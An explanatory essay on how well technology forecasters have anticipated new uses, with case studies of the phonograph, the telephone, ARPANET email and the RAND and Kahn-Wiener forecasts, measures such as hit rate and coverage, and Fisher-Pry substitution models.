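# Can forecasters anticipate uses of technology that do not yet exist?

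## What is a new category of use, and when has a forecast anticipated one?

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will invent, when it will work and how they will use it. Governments, companies and researchers rely on these forecasts to decide what to fund, build or guard against. Forecasts of use have a poor reputation. Critics usually complain that forecasters describe what an invention will replace but miss the new things people will do with it.

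The phonograph, the first machine that could record sound and play it back, is a familiar example. In *The Phonograph and its Future*, published in the North American Review in 1878, its inventor, Thomas Edison, expected its "main utility" to be letter-writing and other dictation, and he was designing the standard model for that purpose. A businessman who spoke his letters into the machine could "dispense with the clerk". Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry* describes how companies then sold the phonograph and its rival, the graphophone, as mechanical replacements for the stenographer. By 1892 they were also selling music. That year The Phonogram, the phonograph companies' own journal, carried an advertisement for records of bands, orchestras, banjos and vocalists in the same issue as an article on "Dictators and Dictation". Music later became the main business.

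### Uses, and ways of missing them

A category of use is a kind of purpose people use a technology for, such as sending messages, listening to music or committing fraud. It is broader than any one product or incident. An emergent use is a category of use that was not established when the forecaster wrote, even if the purpose itself is ancient. For example, people had always listened to music, but in 1878 nobody habitually listened to recordings of it.

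A displacement forecast is a forecast that a new technology will take over a function that an existing product, service or job already performs. Edison's remark about the clerk is one, and the telephone's promoters made another. According to Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, they reasoned that people would use the telephone in the same way as the telegraph because it descended from the telegraph. Telephone companies complained about frivolous calls and did not understand what customers wanted until the 1920s, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. A displacement forecast can still point towards an emergent use. Edison expected a singing phonograph to replace the musical box, which partly anticipated the record industry.

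Edison's article gives music a paragraph, in which a friend sings into the machine on a morning call and the recording delights company in the evening. This kind of miss is a misweighting, in which the forecaster lists a use but judges it far less or far more important than it turns out to be. The misjudgement had practical consequences. Edison admitted that recordings lost some quality of tone but called this "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus", which was true for dictation but not for music.

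An omission is a miss in which nobody listed the use. Benedict Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, revisits a 1964 survey in which RAND, an American research institute, asked experts about the developments of the coming decades. The experts listed automated air traffic control, computerised taxation and household robots, but not general-purpose computing, the internet or mobile phones. The missing items are technologies rather than uses, but the list also left out anything people would do only because they had a connected computer in their pocket.

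Misweightings and omissions need different remedies. Forecasters can correct a misweighting by judging their entries better, for instance by attaching probabilities and tracking their accuracy. These methods don't help with an omission, because there is no entry to judge. Someone has to add to the list, or stop consulting lists and observe what people are doing.

A forecast can anticipate a new use but get the date wrong. RAND's experts expected machine translation by 1990. It took longer, but anyone who had prepared for it had prepared for the right thing, although a thirty-year delay can bankrupt a company. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) records whether an event happened and, separately, whether it happened on time. "On time" means within 30% of the forecast's length either way, so a forecast made in 1990 for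 the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The method that looks best can depend on which of these is measured. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while expert opinion gave the highest number of forecasts that came true at all.

### Hit rate and coverage

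The hit rate is the share of forecast uses that came about. Coverage is the share of uses that came about which somebody had forecast. If $F$ is the set of uses on the forecaster's list and $U$ the set of uses that eventually mattered, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{|F \cap U|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap U|}{|U|}.$$

Suppose a forecaster lists 20 uses for a new device, and 9 of them come about. In the end, 30 uses matter, including those 9. The hit rate is 9/20, or 45%, and coverage is 9/30, or 30%. The other 21 uses are omissions.

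A forecaster can easily inflate either number alone. The same forecaster could have had a hit rate of 100% and coverage below 7% by listing only the two safest uses. A list of 500 uses would probably raise coverage but sharply lower the hit rate. Weather forecasters know this problem. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, illustrates it with a made-up year in which forecasters predict rain on 120 days. It rains on 105 days, including 82 of those they predicted. The hit rate, as defined here, is 82/120, or 68%, and coverage is 82/105, or 78%. Meteorologists use "hit rate" for the 78%.

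Neither measure shows whether a forecaster misjudged the importance of a use. Edison's list would get the same credit for music if he had put music first. Finding such errors requires comparing the importance the forecaster gave each use with the importance it turned out to have.

Most published evaluations of forecasts measure only the hit rate, because they start from the forecasts and check what became of them. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could establish the outcome of 435. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 and reported that fewer than half were good and timely. Conservationists have done the same with horizon scans, which are organised searches for issues that few people have noticed. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019),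 in *Ten years on*, reviewed the 15 issues from the first global conservation scan. According to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, five had become major global issues and six more had grown in importance. In Spain, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, started from 338 health technologies that a scanning programme had flagged. In a preliminary analysis of those from the programme's main sources, 31% had later received a full assessment.

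Mullins put the RAND survey's success rate at about 16% across 61 forecasts. That rate covers only forecasts the experts made, so it doesn't reflect that they left out the internet.

Measuring coverage requires a list of the things that mattered, drawn up without using the forecasts. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, checked the drugs that England's National Horizon Scanning Centre had identified against databases kept by its users and by similar bodies abroad. An earlier study of the same centre is a rare case that measured both coverage and the share of predictions that proved correct. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared the centre's predictions with experts' opinion of each technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had picked out 71% of the technologies that proved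 to have an impact, but only 14% of those it picked out went on to have one.

Those figures describe a system that catches many important technologies by issuing many warnings. The 71% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. It also probably reflects how well the centre judged the importance of technologies it knew about more than whether it overlooked any. Simpson and colleagues report how many unimportant technologies the centre rightly passed over, which one can count only from a fixed, existing list.

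### The problem of grain

Hit rate and coverage both depend on how finely one divides up uses. For example, "people will communicate" covers the telephone, electronic mail and everything since, but "a 140-character public message" covers little beyond one product. A grader who chooses the level of detail after the fact can make nearly any forecaster look very good or very bad.

Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy over 147 predictions. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the records of well-known futurists, went through the list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7%. Luu also traced the story that the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin to a remark that the future would have a realistic accounting of wealth, based on energy. Mullins found a similarly vague forecast in the RAND survey, that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight, rocket-type weapon,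 which already described the bazooka of 1942.

Patent examiners have to decide how specific an earlier document must be to "anticipate" an invention, meaning that it already discloses it. Under the American case law cited in the Japan Patent Office's *Trilateral Project 24.1-Biotechnology*, naming a large class of things does not anticipate a particular member of it, though naming the member always anticipates the class. A court held that naming a class of 20 was enough to anticipate a member, because a skilled reader would picture each one. CLFIP's *2131.02 Genus-Species Situations*, which reproduces the American examiners' manual, adds that a document clearly naming an item anticipates it no matter how many other items it names. That rule makes sense for deciding whether someone had already had an idea, but it is too generous for forecasts, because it would credit a forecast for listing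 a use regardless of how much weight the forecast gave it.

A precise question can still miss what the asker cares about. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* distinguishes this misalignment from ambiguity, and fixing one problem can cause the other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), who ran tournaments in which people put probabilities on set questions, described this in *Edge Master Class 2015* as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question passes the "clairvoyance test", meaning that nobody can argue about who was right once the answer is in. Questions that pass tend to be about small things such as Spanish bond yields, while policymakers want to know whether the eurozone will hold together. Tetlock added that researchers have much better ways to measure the accuracy of forecasts than the quality of questions. This gap is serious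 for emergent uses, because someone must think of a use before writing a question about it, and a tournament cannot score forecasters on uses that its questions leave out.

A workable test of whether a forecast was specific enough to anticipate a use is whether it could have changed what some identifiable person built, bought, banned or guarded against. "People will communicate" fails, because nobody would have done anything differently on hearing it. A catch-all category, such as the "etc., etc." that ends Edison's list, fails for the same reason. "Anyone will be able to publish short remarks to millions of strangers, with no editor in between" passes easily, because a newspaper owner or a libel lawyer could have acted on it, even though it doesn't predict Twitter's 140-character limit. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) use a similar standard in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*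 when they object that forecasting tournaments are misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts.

A forecast can be right about a technology and still fail this test. Evans recounts that in 1990 the research firm TeleGeography correctly foresaw home computers joined to a network and moving data across borders. It concluded that the volume of international telephone calls would rise, and that the rules by which national telephone companies charged one another would have to accommodate this. The forecast fails because a telephone company that believed it would have prepared for more calls, which were an existing use. Edison's paragraph on music passes because a reader in 1878 could have acted on it by hiring singers, though Edison himself gave it too little weight to do so.

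Graders can still disagree about what somebody would have done. They can reduce this problem by naming the person and the preparation before they look up what happened.

### Selection by hindsight

People remember the phonograph, the telephone and electronic mail on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, because they make good stories of surprise. People rarely tell stories about machines that buyers used as the maker intended, so even a long list of famous surprises cannot show how often forecasters miss important uses. Retelling also makes the cases neater than they were. Popular accounts often present Edison's forecast as a numbered list of ten uses, but the 1878 article contains no such list.

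Hindsight can also make forecasters look better than they were, as with Fuller and Bitcoin. Luu faced a similar problem. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found that all of them had poor records, and then added some better forecasters from memory, acknowledging that this could bias the comparison. Choosing the sample before looking at the results guards against this. Mullins took as many forecasts as possible from each document, although Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents, partly for their analytical rigour. A study can also start from the technologies, for instance by taking every medicine approved in a given period and counting the uses doctors later found for each.

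### Threat models as forecasts

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm with or through a system, and how. Developers of advanced AI have adopted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines it in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as "systematically anticipating and identifying" how threat actors might use such systems. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise offers developers a framework to "anticipate, measure, and mitigate" misuse in draft guidance of January 2025.

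These are forecasts of use by people with harmful aims. (Threat models can also cover accidents, which are not uses.) A misuse that nobody modelled is an omission, and one that analysts listed but dismissed as minor may turn out to be a misweighting. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, BABL AI's summary of NIST's first draft, notes that the models' broad applicability makes it difficult to anticipate every misuse.

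A low hit rate may not be a flaw in a threat model. CAWCR points out that forecasters can be right to warn too often when missing an event is serious enough, as with fog at airports. A warning can also prevent the thing it warns of. Simpson and colleagues raise this about health technologies, and it applies more strongly to crimes. Coverage is a more informative measure for threat models, but it depends on people noticing and reporting harms, usually in an incident record, which is a database of past harms or failures.

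AI companies' safety frameworks are also limited in scope. They deal mainly with "high-severity or extreme risks", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). If a framework omits petty fraud, the company may have anticipated it but left it for others to address.

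## How have past forecasts of new uses fared?

Researchers have graded several long lists of old forecasts, and usually fewer than half of the forecasts came true by the predicted time. The lists mix forecasts of inventions with forecasts of what people would do with them, so the overall scores are weak evidence about new uses. Some individual forecasts are more informative, as is one study that compared predictions of technical change with predictions of its effects. The lists can't include uses that nobody predicted, and the best evidence about those comes from the histories of particular inventions, such as the telephone, the phonograph and the ARPANET.

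### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright later had eight experts from industry and universities grade each forecast independently. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 "just wrong" and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

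In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) counts about 45% of the forecasts as accurate. The threshold was fairly lenient, since a forecast would average exactly 2 and count as accurate if four judges gave it a 1 and the other four thought it hadn't happened yet. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such grades is technically improper, but guesses that this matters little to the overall picture. The judges also disagreed widely about how many forecasts had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded entries, such as satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

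Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better result. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or only that they gave most of them a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each.

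Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have accepted even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they considered everything on the main list more likely than anything on the second, they gave each item a better than 83% chance and should have expected at least 83 successes, but they got about 45. Ordinary overconfidence is much milder. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of the answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

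It is harder to say whether 45% was a poor result. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so we can't tell which successes would have seemed obvious at the time.

When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. This counts somewhat against the idea that computing took forecasters by surprise. But two of the four best-rated forecasts on the whole list were "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses. A computer maker or a telephone company could have acted on either, but neither described anything new that people would do. Businesses already used computers in 1967, and the first forecast was that more of them would.

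The entry on lasers is a better test because it consists almost entirely of uses. The laser was seven years old when Kahn and Wiener predicted that people would use lasers and masers, their microwave counterparts, for sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and defensive weapons. The judges put this among the four best forecasts too. Most of these uses were new, and Kahn and Wiener listed them early enough for a manufacturer to prepare. So forecasters can sometimes predict new uses for an invention as well as what it will replace.

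The entry received a high grade despite some errors. It lost no marks for including power transmission by laser, which remains rare. Kahn and Wiener also lost none for leaving out medicine, printing and recorded music, although surgeons' lasers, laser printers and compact disc players all became common. A generous grader could count the disc player under "sensing", which is another example of the problem of grain.

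One of the four worst-rated forecasts was also about uses. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power generation. They had made this forecast and the one about lasers in the same way, by listing jobs that a powerful recent invention might do, but the method worked much better for lasers.

### Predictions of machines and predictions of their effects

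In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans had made in those years with what had happened. Some predictions were about technical changes, and others were about the effects of those changes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical changes.

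Wise's result is the most direct evidence among the scored studies that forecasters are worse at predicting uses than at predicting machines, but it is still indirect because it doesn't separate uses from other effects. An effect may be a new use, such as driving to the countryside for pleasure, or a consequence of that use, such as traffic jams. The gap for uses alone could therefore be larger or smaller.

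Wise also found that accuracy was at best weakly related to forecasters' general technical expertise and unrelated to their expertise in the particular field. Predictions that things would stay the same were neither more nor less accurate than predictions of change.

The historian Jill Lepore reached a similar view of forecasts made in 1968. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), Lepore concluded that inventors had produced most of the machines people expected, but that most of these had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". This is a historian's judgement rather than a count. In one of Lepore's examples, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, expected people to send pictures and text and to operate distant computers almost as universally as they used the telephone.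 Pierce was right about the technology but made no prediction about its effects that could be graded, writing, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

### Mullins's 435 forecasts

Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy is much larger than Albright's and has stricter rules. Open Philanthropy selected 17 documents, including the RAND survey, *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies of space technology and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mullins dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. To qualify, a forecast had to reach at least ten years ahead, give a clear date, come from an identifiable method and be specific enough to check. Researchers then looked for at least two independent sources on whether and when the event had happened, although they accepted a single authoritative source for 15% of the forecasts. A senior analyst reviewed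 each result.

About 35% of the 435 forecasts succeeded, meaning the event happened close enough to the predicted date. More than half of the events eventually happened. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, with 47 successes out of 128, or 37%. Demographic forecasts did slightly better, at 41%, and economic forecasts did much worse, at 18% or 19%. For *The Year 2000*, Mullins found 12 successes among 32 forecasts, or 37.5%, close to Albright's figure despite the different rules.

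Mullins compared these rates with what a person could achieve by guessing. Mullins assumed that the event happens within a 59-year period and that the guesser picks any year from 1 to 36 years ahead. Because Mullins allowed an error of 30% in either direction, a guess of 18 years has a window of about 11 years, roughly a fifth of the 59. Over all the possible guesses, the expected success rate is 21%.

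The expert results do not support Mullins's claim that every forecasting method did better than the imaginary guesser. After Mullins set aside a few extreme cases, experts had succeeded 10 times in 58, or 17%. The statistical test could show only whether a method did worse than 21%. It did not clearly show that experts did worse, and Mullins took this to mean that they did better, but the sample is too small to tell. In the experts' favour, the guesser had an easier task, because some of the events that real forecasters predicted never happened.

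Mullins did not separate forecasts of uses from forecasts of inventions, but one of the study's examples shows why the difference matters. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 was right, because engineers had built some, but a prediction that they would be commonplace was wrong. A forecast that something will exist can succeed with a single prototype, while a forecast of use depends on what many people choose to do.

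The entry rules also exclude many of the remarks that matter most here. Edison gave no date for his singing phonograph, so Mullins would have had to exclude it. Mullins would also have had to exclude Pierce's admission that he couldn't guess what would follow.

Albright, Wise and Mullins all measured hit rates, so their studies provide almost no evidence about what forecasters omitted. Finding omissions requires comparing a list of forecasts with what came later, as Evans did with the RAND survey.

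### What the RAND experts left out

The RAND survey was the first published study to use the Delphi method, which pools expert opinion without bringing the experts together. Gordon, who wrote up the survey with Olaf Helmer, explains the procedure in *The Delphi Method* (2016). Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously, for instance by giving the year in which people will land on Mars. The organisers report the range of answers, ask those who gave the most extreme answers for their reasons, and share those reasons without names. Everyone then answers again. The aim is to let people change their minds without the loudest or most senior person dominating.

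RAND's panel had 82 members, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. Gordon lists 13 forecasts that were on target, among them organ transplants, synthetic proteins, centralised data banks and automated translation. He also lists five big misses, including fusion power, limited control of the weather and a crewed landing on Mars. Mullins's stricter count was 11 successes out of 61 (18%, though Mullins's table gives 16%). Gordon calls his review cursory, and the gap between the two tallies shows how much a favourable impression can depend on which forecasts one picks and whether the predicted dates have to be right.

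Evans noticed that the experts often put developments in the wrong order. They expected automatic doctors and radar implants for the blind by 1990, but thought that faxing newspapers to people's homes might take until 2020. They also wrongly thought that centralised wiretapping would take until 2030 or never happen. Anyone who relied on the survey would have seen little reason to prepare for such wiretapping, despite its obvious potential for abuse.

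Evans found that the internet and the mobile phone were missing from the list, and further rounds of questions would probably not have added them. Gordon's model questionnaire invites experts to add suggestions, but most of the procedure is for improving the answers about items already on the list.

People outside the panel had already thought of much of what it missed. In 1946 Evans's grandfather, the science-fiction writer Will Jenkins, published "A Logic Named Joe", a story about a worldwide network of computers that starts giving people information it thinks they ought to have. The story described connected home computers 18 years before RAND's survey, whose experts left them off their list. Yet in the 1950s Jenkins could not imagine why his daughter wanted to work.

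### The telephone

In late 1876 William Orton, the president of the Western Union telegraph company, turned down an offer to buy all of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, the refusal earned him a reputation for making the worst decision in American business history. Orton clearly undervalued the telephone, but the story is less useful as evidence about forecasts of use, because the refusal alone does not show which uses he had considered.

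Bell himself had a much better idea of how the telephone would be used. In 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, comparing a telephone network to the gas and water pipes that ran under city streets and branched into each building. Telephone wires could run in the same way from houses, shops and factories to a central office, which would connect any two of them. Subscribers could then talk to each other directly, which the telegraph did not allow. Most people who sent a telegram had to take it to an office and leave it with an operator.

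The companies that sold the telephone modeled its uses on those of the telegraph. Their advertisers recommended it for urgent messages and news, though also for ordering groceries, a new convenience. According to Fischer, customers overturned this model themselves, despite resistance from the industry and its sales agents. *America Calling*, his history of the telephone to 1940, argues more broadly that consumers ultimately decide which uses predominate. According to a *Book Review*, Fischer supports this argument with industry documents, advertisements and quantitative analysis.

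The type of mistake the telephone companies made depends on the date. If the early promoters never considered that people would call friends to chat, that was an omission. Once companies were complaining about frivolous calls, they knew about the use but dismissed it as a nuisance, which was a misweighting. They kept making that second mistake for decades, even though the calls on their own lines were evidence against it.

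Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, though neither its developers nor law enforcement experts had forecast this. People did come to use telephones to report crimes to the police, but the forecasters greatly overrated the effect, perhaps because they considered how telephones would help the police and overlooked that burglars could use them too.

The surviving record of forecasts is patchy. Historians and social scientists, for example, made very few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects before the Second World War. When no forecast of a use survives, it is therefore hard to tell whether nobody foresaw it or someone did but did not write it down.

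### The phonograph

Edison's forecast for the phonograph looks much better as a whole than his preference for dictation over music suggests. In his 1878 article he also suggested recorded books for blind people and hospital patients, recordings of the voices of dying relatives and great statesmen, talking dolls, clocks that announced the time, and a permanent record of telephone conversations.

Most of these uses exist today, although some took a long time. Edison's company began selling a talking doll in 1890 but soon gave up on it. Blind Americans began to receive recorded books on a large scale in the 1930s, more than fifty years after the article. Office dictation, which Edison listed first, became a lasting trade. A grader who only counted how many of the uses came about would score Edison well above Kahn and Wiener.

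Edison's article did not describe the coin-operated phonographs that saloons installed from 1889 to play music. Whether this counts as an omission depends on whether hearing a song in a bar is a different use from hearing one at home.

### Electronic mail on the ARPANET

People often cite email as a use that nobody foresaw. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds American military research, opened the ARPANET in 1969. In a student thesis, *The Evolution of ARPANET email*, Hardy (1996) argues that mail "never factored into early ARPANET plans" and that its creation in 1971 was "completely unanticipated".

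Hardy has some good evidence. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, set out the idea of such a network in two early documents. In a 1960 paper he imagined "thinking centers" that would share large memories and sophisticated programs. In a 1963 memorandum he gave many examples of how research sites could use one another's resources. He did not mention people writing to each other in either document. The formal plan of 1968 likewise justified the network as a way to share resources.

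Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built the network's switching computers, gave the same account of the project's purpose in *A History of the ARPANET* (1981). The two objectives were to gain experience in connecting computers and to make computer research more productive through sharing. Without sharing, each computer centre had to recreate the programs and data it needed. ARPA estimated in 1969 that this duplication more than doubled the national cost of software, so a message service would have looked trivial next to the possible savings.

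But Hardy goes too far in calling email unanticipated. Lawrence Roberts, who was in charge of the project, wrote about it in the plan for the network that he presented at a conference in October 1967, four years before anyone sent email across it. Shoch (2023) quotes the passage in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 45, Issue 38*. Under the heading "Message Service", Roberts wrote that a network could carry messages between people, and that this could also serve education and conferences. But he called it "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers".

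Roberts later remembered the 1967 paper differently. In 1986 he listed the five reasons he said it had given for building the network, and the second was "Electronic mail service (mailbox service)", without the original reservation. *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022) lists the same event as "Email is offered as one rationale for the ARPANET". The 1967 text supports neither the accounts that make the planners look blind to mail nor those that make them look as if they had wanted it from the start.

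This can fairly be called a misweighting, although Roberts was explaining why ARPA should pay for a network, not predicting how people would spend their time on it. A use can be a poor reason to build something and still become its most popular feature. But the planners' expectations about traffic also suggest a misweighting. *The ARPA Network*, an early description of the project, proposed estimating traffic from the sharing of hardware, "probably the first activity within the network", though it acknowledged that such estimates were extremely difficult.

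The planners also had working examples of computer mail. In Multicians' *The History of Electronic Mail*, Tom Van Vleck describes a mail program he helped create in 1965 for a computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The system had hundreds of registered users, who could log in from remote terminals. Businesses also had networks for messages. Bolt Beranek and Newman mention several airline reservation networks, and Roberts wrote in 1967 that earlier attempts to link computers had usually aimed either to share work between machines or to handle messages between people. People could already send mail on a single computer, and the ARPANET let them write to someone at another site.

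That addition took very little work. Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, had one program that added messages to a recipient's mailbox file and another that copied files between computers on the network. In 1971 he combined them so that a message could go into a mailbox on another machine. He described the result as "a natural extension" of the mail people already had. He used his second message to announce the service and explain how to address mail with the @ sign.

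Mail soon became "by far the biggest use of the Net", according to an ARPANET user quoted by Hardy. Roberts received so much of it that he wrote his own program to manage his inbox, according to the history *The Computer as a Communication Device* (2019). A 1968 paper of the same title, by Licklider and Robert Taylor, discussed people interacting through computers but did not explicitly describe messages from one person to another.

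The importance of network mail was much easier to see once people had used it for a few years. Myer and Dodds (1976) wrote in *Notes on the Development of Message Technology* that it was now plain to the ARPA community that message services had "enormous potential" to change how all sectors of society communicated. In the 1978 version of their report on the project, Bolt Beranek and Newman's engineers predicted that the techniques of network mail were "going to sweep the country". Both forecasts were correct, and both came before most of the public had ever sent an electronic message.

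### Omission, misweighting or success?

The table classifies each forecast by what its authors knew or wrote at the time.

| Forecaster | Use | Treatment in the forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1878 | Direct conversation between any two subscribers | Central to his plan | Success |
| Early telephone promoters | Sociable calls | Apparently ignored, later discouraged | Possible omission, then misweighting |
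| Journalists and reformers | Defeating crime by telephone | Expected to work | Misweighting (too high) |
| Edison, 1878 | Recorded music | Listed below dictation | Misweighting |
| Edison, 1878 | Recorded books for blind people | Listed | Success |
| Licklider, 1960 and 1963 | Messages between people on a network | Absent | Omission |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Centralised wiretapping | Listed for 2030 or never | Misweighting |
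| RAND panel, 1964 | Everyday use of connected, general-purpose computers | Absent | Omission |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Cutting, welding, measuring and communicating with lasers | Listed as very likely | Success |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Mining and excavation with nuclear explosives | Listed as very likely | Misweighting (too high) |
| Roberts, 1967 | Messages between people on a network | Listed as unimportant | Misweighting |
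| Bolt Beranek and Newman, 1978 | Network mail for the general public | Expected to spread widely | Success |

The verdict on a single use can change with the forecaster. Licklider left out messages between people, while Roberts, who took charge of the project a few years later, included them but thought them unimportant. If a use counts as omitted only when nobody had listed it, neither of the two clear omissions in the table qualifies. Messages were already a familiar use of computers when ARPA drew up its 1968 plan, and Jenkins had described the connected home computer in a 1946 magazine story. For practical purposes, it matters more whether the use was on the list of the people who had to make a decision. By that standard, the connected home computer still counts as an omission by RAND, because a magazine story was no help to a government office that relied on the survey.

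Misweightings outnumber omissions in the table, but this is weak evidence that they are more common, because misweightings are easier to document. Historians can show a misweighting by finding and quoting a single sentence, as Roberts did, but to establish a true omission they must search everything written at the time and fail to find the use.

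## Is the displacement of existing products and jobs easier to forecast?

Anyone forecasting that a new product will replace an old one can start with data on the old product's market. In 1960, American steelmakers knew what steel was used for, who bought it and roughly how much they would buy the next year. A forecaster only had to estimate how much of that steel would come from new kinds of furnace. Nobody had comparable figures for sociable telephone calls in 1876, because nobody was making them yet. Forecasters of displacement can therefore use a mathematical model. Its forecasts have been fairly accurate over short periods for products that were already losing market share, but less accurate over decades. Forecasts of which jobs machines would take over have been worse.

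### The Fisher-Pry model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed what became the standard model:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = e^{b(t-t_0)}$$

Here $f$ is the newcomer's share of the market, $1-f$ is the old product's share, $t_0$ is the date when the two shares are equal, and $b$ sets the speed of substitution. The ratio on the left, the newcomer's share divided by the old product's, grows by the same percentage every year.

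Suppose a new product has 10% of the market in year 0 and 20% in year 2. Its odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25 in two years or 1.5 a year, so $b = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. It reaches 50% when its odds reach 1, nine times their original value, which takes $\ln 9 / 0.405$, or about 5.4 years. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the share in year 2 was really 18%, the product reaches 50% in year 6.5, and if it was 22%, in year 4.7.

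The equation for how users switch to a new technology is the same as one for how an epidemic spreads. *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development* (Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka, 1996) lists the assumptions needed to derive it: the number of potential users never changes, they all meet one another equally often, each meeting between a user and a non-user has the same chance of converting the non-user, and nobody switches back. Under these assumptions, the rate of switching is $df/dt = b f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of potential users who have switched and $b$ is a constant. Switching is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again at the end, so the share follows an S-shaped curve over time.

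In the basic model, the newcomer eventually takes the whole market. Replacing $1-f$ with $F-f$ caps its share at a ceiling $F$. With a ceiling of 60%, the same two observations put the 50% mark at year 7 instead of 5.4, and the old product permanently keeps 40% of the market. A forecaster can't determine from two years of data which version to use, and more data may not settle it either. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that standard ways of fitting these curves tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is already visible.

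The equation has no term for demand that did not exist before. The share $f$ is a fraction of a market whose size the forecaster has to get from elsewhere, and Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka explicitly separate predicting the share from predicting the market's size. For a town that sends 100,000 telegrams a year, the model might give the date at which half of those messages will go by telephone. If the townspeople also make two million calls to chat with friends, $f$ does not include those calls. A forecaster could redefine the market to include them, but would first have to think of them.

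### How accurate have substitution forecasts been?

Fisher and Pry reported that their curve fitted existing data on a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well". This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a forecaster has to draw the curve before the later data exist. The traditional way of fitting such models also ignores that each year's market share depends heavily on the previous year's, and *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* argues that this makes it inadequate for forecasting.

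A better check is a backtest, which fits a model to early data only and compares its predictions with what happened next. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka did this with a related model that allows more than two competitors. Using world energy data from 1862 to 1882, they got good predictions of the shares of wood, coal and oil for about fifty years. The errors grew after 1930, mainly because the model left out natural gas, which came into use in 1885. In a similar backtest on American steel, ten years of data on the open-hearth furnace gave good predictions for 50 or 60 years, until improved electric furnaces made them inaccurate. Even a displacement forecast can go wrong because it leaves out a competitor that does not yet exist.

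When Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka fitted the model to data from 1960 to 1990, it projected that nuclear power would supply almost all of the world's energy by around 2030. They called this very improbable and built other scenarios by choosing lower values for nuclear power's future competitiveness. They were right to do so, but they had to rely on their own judgement for the most important number in the forecast.

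Energy also provides a famous forecast that researchers can check against later events. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) extended the Fisher-Pry model to several competing fuels. New fuels gain share along an S-curve and old ones lose it along another, while one fuel in between gets whatever is left. The model fit consistently well across about 300 datasets, from the whole world to individual electricity systems. They predicted a fairly rapid end for coal, a large role for natural gas, and a negligible role for solar power over the next fifty years.

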